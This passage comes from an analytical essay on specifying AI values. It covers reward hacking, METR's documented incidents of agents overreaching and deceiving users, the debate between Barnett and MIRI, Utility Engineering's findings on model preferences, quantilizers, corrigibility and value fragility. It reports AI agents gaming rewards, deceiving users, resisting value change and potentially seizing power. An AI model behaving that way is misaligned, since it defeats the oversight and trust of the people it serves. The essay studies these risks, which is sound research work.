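A rough way to separate the two explanations would be to give several models the same task and instructions. If one model followed the rules and another broke them, the instructions were clear enough for at least one model to follow. The comparison would be imperfect because a model that can complete the task within the rules has less need to break them.

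The cause may still be an earlier specification error. If a model earned high rewards for cheating during training, its developers specified the wrong aim, even if its users later gave it clear instructions. The same act can therefore result from the developer's misspecified reward and also ignore the user's intention. These investigations show that models sometimes ignore a clear intention, but none traces each failure to its origin in training, so we can't tell from them what proportion of reward hacking begins with a bad specification.

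People have so far been able to catch this behaviour. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, includes 25 incidents that involved both overreach and deception in its *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. In five of them, the agent took steps that could have fooled its user even on closer inspection. But no agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence from its logs. Routine monitoring could therefore have caught all 25 incidents, though a superintelligence might not leave such evidence.

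### Whether language models have solved part of the problem

Reward hacking shows that a model may not do what people want even when it can identify what that is. The evidence on how well models can identify what people want is more encouraging. Matthew Barnett (2023) argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that GPT-4 had already made one part of the old worry about specifying values look too pessimistic.

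Much of that worry came from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including Yudkowsky, Soares and Rob Bensinger. In one essay, Yudkowsky imagined someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building and who wishes for her to be further from its centre. A genie that takes the wish literally might throw her out of the building. The wish leaves out her health and much else, and Yudkowsky argued that a complete wish would have to contain all the judgements the person would make. Soares used the flooded cauldron to make a similar point in a 2017 talk.

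Barnett distinguishes three things an AI might do:

- Understand what people value, without necessarily revealing it.
- Tell people, openly and on request, how good an outcome is.
- Care about bringing good outcomes about.

GPT-4 usually gives sensible answers to moral questions and does what people mean instead of what they literally say. Barnett argues that someone could therefore ask such a model whether an outcome is good and use its answers as a value function about as accurate as an ordinary person's judgement. MIRI's writers had described producing such a function as hard, and Barnett thinks they should conclude that it is easier than they expected. He agrees that MIRI never doubted that a superintelligence would understand human values, and he does not claim that GPT-4 cares about them.

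Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He argued that the difficulty is getting an AI to prefer what people value, and a model's good answers about values do not achieve this. On his account, the complexity of values matters because it makes the right preferences a smaller target, which training is unlikely to hit by chance.

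Bensinger said that MIRI had never considered a readable value function an important part of the problem, and asked how anyone would use one to make a superintelligence safer. One commenter replied that a program could also "dial a random phone number" and ask whoever answered what was good. That specification would also be very short, but it would not help much. Another commenter thought the comparison unfair, because a stranger on the phone is slow and knows little about the decision, while a language model could be part of the AI and have access to all of the AI's information.

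Soares's objection bears more directly on specification. He argues that it is harder to find a concept that remains good when a powerful system optimises for it than to know that you should call an ambulance when a woman is in labour and your car has a flat tyre. Ordinary people can't find such a concept directly either. He thinks a careful person could do it indirectly, by pointing the AI at a process of reflection, as CEV does. But he expects worse results from pointing the AI at a language model's picture of human reflection, because small flaws in the picture would lead to large differences in where the reflection ended.

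Barnett asked for a moral task that people could do but models would still be unable to do by about 2028. Soares, with reservations, suggested training a model only on text written up to 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He did not expect upcoming models to propose something like coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). He admitted that this would test originality more than knowledge of what is worth optimising.

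Barnett also questioned whether the standard was fair. Yudkowsky has said that he worries about getting AIs not to kill everyone, rather than getting them to match human values exactly. If ordinary human judgement is too poor for that, Barnett argued, it is odd that Yudkowsky would rather rely on people with enhanced intelligence. One reader answered that even a very moral person might not be safe with godlike power, because being a good neighbour doesn't make someone a good judge or general, and people have thought very little about how to be a good "god-emperor".

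Part of the dispute arises because Barnett and his critics use "human values" differently. Barnett mostly means what people say when asked about particular outcomes, whereas his critics often mean something closer to what people would want after extensive reflection. GPT-4's answers are good evidence about the first but much weaker evidence about the second.

Barnett's narrower claim seems right. Nobody now needs to define a happy life by hand, and current models rarely make the genie's mistake. In a restatement a year later, he said that the old picture of a general AI rigidly pursuing a literal goal did not fit language models well. But he came very close to Soares's worry when he conceded that "weird bugs" might appear if an AI optimised a human-level specification to the extreme, and that people would still need ways to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

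A language model that scores outcomes is a learned proxy, so Gao and colleagues' results apply to it. One commenter gave the example of a harmful text that the judging model would score highly. An agent that aims for high scores has a reason to produce that text. Checking the judging model on thousands of ordinary outcomes might never reveal the error, just as random checks would miss the spike in Cross and colleagues' model.

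Some errors in these judges are already visible. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that language models comparing two answers often favour one because of its position in the prompt, especially when the answers are about equally good. Words such as "more" or "less" also pushed models towards different answers to logically equivalent maths problems. People's judgements have similar flaws, as the disease problem showed, so a model could match human judgement without being reliable enough to optimise.

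Tests of models' moral judgement tend to use cases that people might face. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) studied everyday dilemmas and inferred what models value from the options they chose. It treated each option as expressing one dominant value and relied on another model to identify that value. Its evidence suggests that models may push people who ask for advice towards the same values. Studies like this can show whether a model gives sensible advice about a job or a marriage, but not how it would judge a world of digital minds or a galaxy full of bliss, where people's moral ideas support different conclusions and there is no agreed answer to check against.

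The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* restates their reply in *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier to care about human concepts?* The page accepts that human concepts might become part of what drives an AI, but argues that this would probably still end badly, because caring in exactly the right way is a narrow target. How narrow depends on how fragile human values are, an unresolved question that GPT-4's good answers do little to settle.

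### Whether models have coherent preferences of their own

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that larger language models had surprisingly consistent preferences, given that they learned from the writing of people, whose preferences are inconsistent in many ways. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred. They asked each question several times and in both orders, then combined the answers.

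To find out whether a utility function could explain the choices, they gave each outcome $x$ an average utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$, which allows for noise. The predicted chance that a model prefers $x$ to $y$ is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve below a given point. For example, if two outcomes differ by 1 in average utility and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the better one 84% of the time. The closer these predictions come to choices that were not used to fit the numbers, the better a utility function describes the model.

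The fit improved as models got larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with about 25% if choices were random. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results, as expected-utility theory requires. On open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models picked the option with the highest measured utility more than 60% of the time.

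The models' preferences were consistent, but not necessarily good. Mazeika and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and found that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. The model might deny valuing one country's people more than another's if asked directly. Larger models also gave lower ratings to futures in which their values had changed a great deal, although the researchers say this does not show that present models actively resist such changes.

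*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) repeated this kind of test while varying the context in which the models were deployed. Changing the context shifted the models' preferences far more than rewording the questions or swapping the options. The ranking of 50 varied outcomes stayed mostly the same, but the rates at which models traded one outcome for another changed by large factors. The paper concludes that a model has a family of context-dependent stances rather than one fixed system of values.

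The way Mazeika and colleagues calculate exchange rates may explain part of the difference. They assume that the utility of $N$ units of something is $a\ln N + b$. If $a$ is the same for two countries, the exchange rate between their people's lives is $e^{(b_1-b_2)/a}$. Increasing $b_1-b_2$ by only $0.7a$ doubles this rate. Saving 1,000 lives instead of one adds $6.9a$, so a shift that small would hardly affect the ranking of very different outcomes. A shocking ratio can therefore come from a fairly small difference in utility. But an optimiser dividing resources between people has to use some exchange rate, so it matters if the rate changes with context.

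A model's stated preferences also do not necessarily affect what it does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) offered models outcomes they had said they preferred in return for better work on realistic tasks. They concluded that coherent choices between outcomes are not evidence that the preferences motivate a model or affect its behaviour elsewhere. The museum question is consistent with this, because naming a painting is only stating a choice. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites other studies that found large gaps between the values models state and those their decisions imply. It also cites one in which apparent consistency depended strongly on how researchers asked.

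The disagreement resembles the one about people, whose choices between bets conflicted with the prices they put on them. Mazeika and colleagues have good evidence that large models answer one kind of question consistently, but the later studies are good evidence that this consistency doesn't extend to every context or to what the models do. The results therefore don't show that a more powerful version of a model would pursue the measured utility function. A future system could still have a stable aim, since consistency increased with scale in the models tested.

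None of this shows that human values are coherent, because a model can learn from millions of people who contradict themselves and one another and still end up with a ranking that has few cycles. Training has settled comparisons that people leave open or answer inconsistently. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models' utilities were more alike, and suggest overlapping training data as the reason. If so, training may settle these comparisons in similar ways across models without anyone having chosen how, and agreement between models is not independent evidence that they have learned human values correctly.

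Mazeika and colleagues propose choosing a model's preferences deliberately. They retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, using profiles based on US census data. The retraining reduced the model's political bias, and the effect carried over to new scenarios. The experiment suggests that developers can change a model's stated preferences once they have a target, but the researchers set this target by choosing to simulate Americans and combine their views in a particular way. An assembly drawn from another country, or one that combined its members' views differently, could have given the model different but equally coherent preferences.

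## Acting well without a complete specification

If an AI could act acceptably on an incomplete or slightly wrong aim, nobody would have to decide whose values to simulate or how to combine them. Some proposals would have the AI optimise less hard. Others would give it smaller tasks, let people correct it, or tell it how to behave instead of what to achieve. Each gives up some of what an extreme optimiser could do.

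### Choosing at random from the best actions

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduced the quantilizer, an algorithm that Jessica Taylor, one of the institute's researchers, had designed as an alternative to maximising. It works in three steps:

1. Start with a set of trusted actions and a probability for each, such as how likely a person would be to take it.
2. Rank the actions by the AI's utility function and keep only the best 1% of the total probability, or some other share.
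3. Pick one of the remaining actions at random, in proportion to the original probabilities.

Discarding 99% of the probability and scaling up the rest makes each remaining action 100 times as likely, so the expected harm can grow by a factor of at most 100. If a person would cause a disaster with probability 0.0001, the quantilizer will cause one with probability at most 0.01. It reaches that limit only if every disastrous action is in the top-scoring 1%. A maximiser has no such limit, because if a disastrous action scores highest, the maximiser will always choose it.

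The guarantee holds even if nobody knows what the utility function leaves out. A quantilizer is also unlikely to build a maximiser to do its job. An AI that accepts any plan with a 99.9% chance of filling the cauldron might build a maximiser to fill it, but a quantilizer will build one only if people sometimes would.

A 1% chance of disaster is still far too high if the disaster would kill everyone. The guarantee also gets weaker when the AI makes many choices. Suppose a disaster takes two steps, and a person takes each one time in 100 and both one time in 10,000. An AI that picks each step separately from the best 1% could take both every time, because each selection can make a step 100 times more likely. It could avoid this by choosing a whole plan at once, but for a long project the plan would have to cover every contingency in advance.

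The same factor limits the benefits. If a person would find a cure for cancer once in a billion attempts, a 1% quantilizer will find one at most once in 10 million.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined how selective a quantilizer should be. Carey divides the true value of an action into the score that the AI sees and a hidden part that the designers left out. Suppose the hidden part is never positive and costs $k$ on average across the trusted actions. If the AI chooses from the best share $q$, then

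$$E[\text{true value}] \ge E[\text{score}] - \frac{k}{q}.$$

The table shows this guarantee for $k = 0.1$ and scores that follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| AI chooses from | Average score | Largest average hidden loss | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trusted actions | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Best 50% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Best 20% | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
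| Best 10% | 1.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Best 1% | 2.7 | 10 | −7.3 |

Of these options, the best 20% gives the highest guarantee. Designers would need to know $k$ to work this out, but $k$ measures what they failed to describe.

The guarantee disappears if the hidden part can be good without limit. Suppose 1% of a person's actions do 1,000 units of hidden harm and another 1% do 1,000 units of hidden good. The hidden effects average out to zero, so the person looks safe, but the best-scoring 1% may be the harmful ones. Carey proved that only plain imitation of the person has a guarantee in this situation.

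Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with faulty scores. AIs that maximised the score leaned forward and fell over instead of hopping, kept a car on a hill instead of driving it to the finish, and trapped a pinball between two bumpers. Quantilizers that learned from human play did better than the maximisers on all three. They also beat plain imitation at hopping, but did somewhat worse than it on the other two tasks.

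Random choice can help even without a human to imitate. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) considers an AI whose reward signal is wrong in some states. Suppose 100 states appear to be worth at least 0.9, but five of them are worth nothing. An AI that picks one of the 100 at random gets at least 0.855 on average, while a maximiser may pick a faulty state. This depends on faulty states being a small share of those that look good. If errors are heavy-tailed and the threshold is high enough, nearly all the states that look good could be faulty.

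### Optimising a poor proxy a little

Marklund and colleagues, who calculated the minimum information that a safe objective needs, also proved that an AI can do some good with much less. They call this result Goldilocks' Law. However little information designers can provide about their values, some proxy containing no more than that information will do better than no optimisation if the AI optimises it to a certain limited degree. The theorem mainly requires that some of the behaviours that look best to someone with no information may turn out better than others.

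In their model, the AI starts with equal probabilities for all of these behaviours. It then moves towards the ones with higher scores, but pays a penalty for moving away from where it started. The result is that

$$P(\text{plan}) \propto e^{\lambda s},$$

where $s$ is the plan's score and $\lambda$ is the optimisation pressure. Suppose there are 10,000 plans. Of these, 5,000 are worth nothing and score 0, another 4,999 are worth 1 and score 1, and one is a disaster that is worth −100 but scores 3.

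| Pressure ($\lambda$) | Chance of disaster | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.11% | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.95% | −0.08 |
| 3 | 7.1% | −6.3 |
| 10 | Nearly 100% | About −100 |

A little optimisation pressure makes the AI more likely to choose a good plan than a useless one, while the disaster is still very rare. Under a lot of pressure, the AI almost always chooses the disaster.

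The theorem doesn't show how to find the right pressure, and the gain may be tiny. It also guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists, so a particular proxy may not help. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes four possible patterns as optimisation increases: true quality may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout.

Marklund and colleagues see two common training practices as applications of their idea: penalising a model for departing from its base model, and stopping training early. Both also limit how much the model can improve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) proves that limiting a model's distance from its base model limits how much the score can overstate its performance, if the size of the errors at each distance has a known bound. Somebody still has to establish that bound, and heavy-tailed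 errors can be huge even when the model is still very close to its base model.

Developers could instead make the reward model more cautious. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes further training that makes a reward model less likely to overrate unfamiliar answers. Language models trained with this reward model did better without a penalty than with one.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, raise a more basic objection to the penalty. The base model is only an imitation of people, and an advanced AI can stay close to the imitation while doing things those people never would. Suppose a person would never send a threatening email. Because the imitator is based on a limited record of that person, it still gives the email a small probability in an unfamiliar situation. An AI can then send the email without moving far from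 the imitator.

In the theorem, the imitator assigns weight to every computer program that might describe the person, with more weight for shorter programs. One such program behaves like the person until something new happens and then maximises the reward. If this program is 20 bits longer than one that describes only the person, it gets about a millionth as much weight. Past data can't lower its relative weight, because both programs have made the same predictions so far. An AI could therefore wait for something new to happen, start maximising, and incur a total penalty of only about 20 bits over its lifetime. More training data would help only by making simple new events rarer, and it would do so extremely slowly.

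When Cohen and colleagues trained a language model with this kind of penalty, they found a weaker form of the problem, which they describe as bad but not catastrophic. They suggest an imitator that asks for help when unsure what the person would do. In theory this avoids the problem, but people would have to answer its questions, and an exact version would take too much computation to build.

### Limited tasks and correctable AI

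An AI needs a much shorter description of human values to design a vaccine than to design the future, because people still decide what happens after the vaccine is designed. Even on a limited task, the AI has to avoid serious side effects, as the flooded cauldron shows. But a limited task gives it less reason to gather resources, and people can judge the result before they set the next task.

Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) makes a similar case for AI that people can correct. Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic, borrows two terms from Yudkowsky. A "sovereign" AI has values good enough that people could let it optimise the whole future without correcting it. A "corrigible" AI has imperfect values but follows instructions, lets people shut it down or change it, and doesn't try to seize power. Carlsmith thinks people should aim for corrigible AI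 and put off deciding whether to build a sovereign one. Even a sovereign AI with perfect values would probably take over the world, though it would use its power well.

Making an AI uncertain about what people want, as in an assistance game, is not enough to make it corrigible, since it might scan their brains to find out. Carlsmith would have the AI treat obedience more as a rule about its own actions. It would check whether each action follows its instructions, and it would obey an order to shut down even if it then obeyed fewer orders in total.

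This kind of rule is hard to fit into a single utility function. Someone who follows a rule against lying will refuse to lie now, even if refusing leads them to tell five lies later. A utility function that penalised each of their lies equally would favour lying now. Carlsmith thinks a utility function that changes over time could describe such a person. He also doubts that the risk of being money-pumped would put much pressure on an AI to abandon such rules.

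Many useful tasks, such as making money over the next ten years, will still give an AI reasons to evade its rules. If it must not lie, it may find a way to gain power without lying. The AI will also break a rule when the stakes are high if the rule has too little weight, but if a rule against lying has too much, the AI may become so obsessed with avoiding the slightest chance of saying something false that it is useless.

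### The long reflection

If AI remained correctable, people could take their time working out what they ultimately value. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) calls this the long reflection. Humanity would first make itself safe from extinction and similar catastrophes, then think for as long as necessary about what future would be best, and only then do anything irreversible. Unlike in CEV, real people would do the reflecting, so nobody would have to define an idealised person or predict what that person would conclude.

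Waiting might sacrifice little value, even on the view that value grows in proportion to resources. Ord estimates that the part of the universe people could affect shrinks by about one part in five billion each year, so ten thousand years of reflection would put about two millionths of it out of reach. People who would die during the wait, but could otherwise have lived for centuries, would lose much more.

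The plan still requires some value judgements. Somebody would have to stop impatient groups from acting early and decide which actions were irreversible. Different starting points could also lead real people to different conclusions, just as the order of the arguments did for Anna.

*Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, the next essay in Carlsmith's series, argues that people will have to extend their concepts to a world that AI has greatly changed, and will probably want AI's help with this. An AI that extended "harmless" slightly differently from how people would could then influence the outcome of their reflection, even if it never disobeyed an instruction.

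### Norms for a role

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences instead. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes replacing preferences with standards suited to an AI's social role. A system with a narrow job would follow the standards for that job, and a general assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant. The people affected by the AI would negotiate these standards, which connects this proposal to those for a fair process.

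An AI that advises a city on its budget, for example, could follow the norms of a good civil servant. It would set out what a new hospital and a new school would each cost and achieve, and leave the choice to the elected council. Nobody would have to rank the hospital against the school in advance, so the AI could be useful even if people's values didn't determine which was better. According to the paper, learned reward functions can still be useful in narrow tasks where people are willing to trade one value off against another.

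Under this proposal, society would have many AIs with different standards instead of one that optimised humanity's combined preferences. People who disagree about the best future may still agree that an accountant should not help with fraud.

One weakness is that existing roles developed around human abilities. We expect a civil servant to give honest advice, but no civil servant can predict exactly which true statements would make the council choose the school. An AI that could do this might follow every existing norm and still make the decision itself. People would need new norms for such an AI, and would have less experience to base them on.

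### A written constitution

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models relies mainly on Claude's judgement. It uses words such as "good" and "wise" in their ordinary senses instead of defining them, and it explains its guidance so that Claude can apply it to cases nobody foresaw. It gives very high priority to not undermining human oversight, above Claude's broader ethical judgement, because training might have given Claude bad values without anyone noticing.

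The constitution also contains a short list of things Claude must never do, such as helping anyone make weapons that could kill huge numbers of people. These rules restrict only Claude's own actions and don't require it to stop other people from making such weapons, so Claude can obey all of them by refusing to act. This avoids one problem Carlsmith raises with absolute rules, which is that every available option might break one of them.

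A document like this can call for both honesty and kindness without specifying how to trade one off against the other. But it can be this vague only because Claude has already learned from human writing what the words mean. Much of the specification is therefore in the model rather than the text. Two models might act differently on the same sentence, and it would be hard to predict in which cases. Training also has to make the model follow the document, not just discuss it well.

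Smart and colleagues argue that institutions too readily accept that such training has worked. They say the European Parliament chose Claude to provide access to its archives because Anthropic claimed its constitutional method made the model value-aligned, even though nobody had independently evaluated the method.

### Whether a near miss is fatal

All these rules and norms might still be useless if an AI learned a slightly different version of them. Carlsmith summarises the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) roughly as follows. Current training methods will give AIs a tangle of strange drives that produce good behaviour in training. The world that best satisfied those drives would be nearly worthless by human standards. A superintelligent AI would be able to take over and create that world, so building one with these methods would end in disaster.

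Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect an AI to correct its own values as it gets wiser. In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, on the book's website, they argue that an AI would use its current preferences to decide how to change them. If it wanted to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall, it would approve of that goal because having it leads to more giant cheesecakes. An AI might also remove a good trait such as curiosity if it could calculate which questions were worth investigating and concluded that it no longer needed the trait. Small differences in how AIs revise themselves could lead to very different final goals.

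Carlsmith accepts, for the sake of argument, that value is fragile when an AI optimises hard for long-term goals. But he thinks a corrigible AI can have strange motives as long as they lead to safe behaviour in the situations it actually meets. His example is an AI that has learned "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. The AI would be unsafe only if those cases came up and it behaved dangerously in them, not just oddly.

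In Carlsmith's analogy, an image classifier can identify cats in new photographs even if its concept of a cat differs from ours, but the difference would matter more if we asked it for the most cat-like image possible. Carlsmith thinks following rules of conduct is more like identifying cats. An honest person rules out lies and then chooses between the remaining options for other reasons, rather than looking for the most honest thing they could say.

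This is a good reply for an AI that considers only a few options, but extreme optimisation can exploit a flawed rule much as it exploits a flawed goal. An AI that searches for the most profitable plan its rules allow may choose one that they wrongly allow. Suppose it wrongly classes one plan in a million as honest, and these plans are unusually profitable because they involve deception. An AI that compares ten plans will almost never come across one, while an AI that compares a billion will come across about a thousand and may well choose one of them.

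Carlsmith recognises a version of this problem, and his optimism is mostly about AIs of intermediate ability. People might still be able to block many of these AIs' routes to power, and could use the AIs for research on making later systems safe.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence would constantly be in situations "radically unlike its training environment", because it would be more intelligent and have more options. Carlsmith thinks people might avoid such a sudden change. They could make an AI more intelligent only while it had no dangerous options, then test it before giving it more freedom. They could also keep checking a random sample of its work, so that the AI couldn't tell which tasks people were supervising.

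Carlsmith also points out that nobody has shown corrigibility to be fragile in the way that long-term goals might be. Showing this would require an argument that a slightly different set of rules, with identical results in training, would probably lead an AI to seize power. The argument about self-revision supplies part of that argument, since an AI might discard schmonesty as easily as curiosity. But it relies mainly on analogies with human lives and evolution, so it doesn't establish how likely this is. Carlsmith still calls relying on strange motives "extremely scary" and wants people to move to better methods as soon as they can.

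### Holding back under competition

Other things being equal, an AI that can't break the law will make less money for its owner than one that can. The same is true of an AI that optimises mildly. In the bell-curve example above, choosing from the best 1% of actions instead of the best 20% nearly doubles the average score, from 1.4 to 2.7. A company sees that gain immediately, while the hidden losses may come later or fall on other people. Companies that accept these limits could therefore lose customers to companies that don't.

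Only some commercial pressure favours extreme optimisation. Customers want AIs that follow instructions, and Carlsmith sees no strong commercial reason to build one that optimises every galaxy for the rest of time. Most long-term business goals cover only years. But a company with a limited goal could still reward its AI for pursuing that goal as hard as possible, which can also be dangerous, as the cauldron example shows.

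Restraint would be easier to maintain if it limited an AI's abilities less. Marklund and colleagues suggest letting AIs keep learning what people want while they work, partly by asking about outcomes they are unsure of. This might prevent many errors without limiting the AI so much. Waiting for answers would still slow it down, though, so companies would be tempted to have it ask less often.

Companies could also agree on limits to how capable their AIs may be, so that none would lose customers by holding back. They would need a way to measure capability, and that measure would be another proxy. If it tracked only some abilities, a company could stay within the limits and still train its models harder on a flawed objective.
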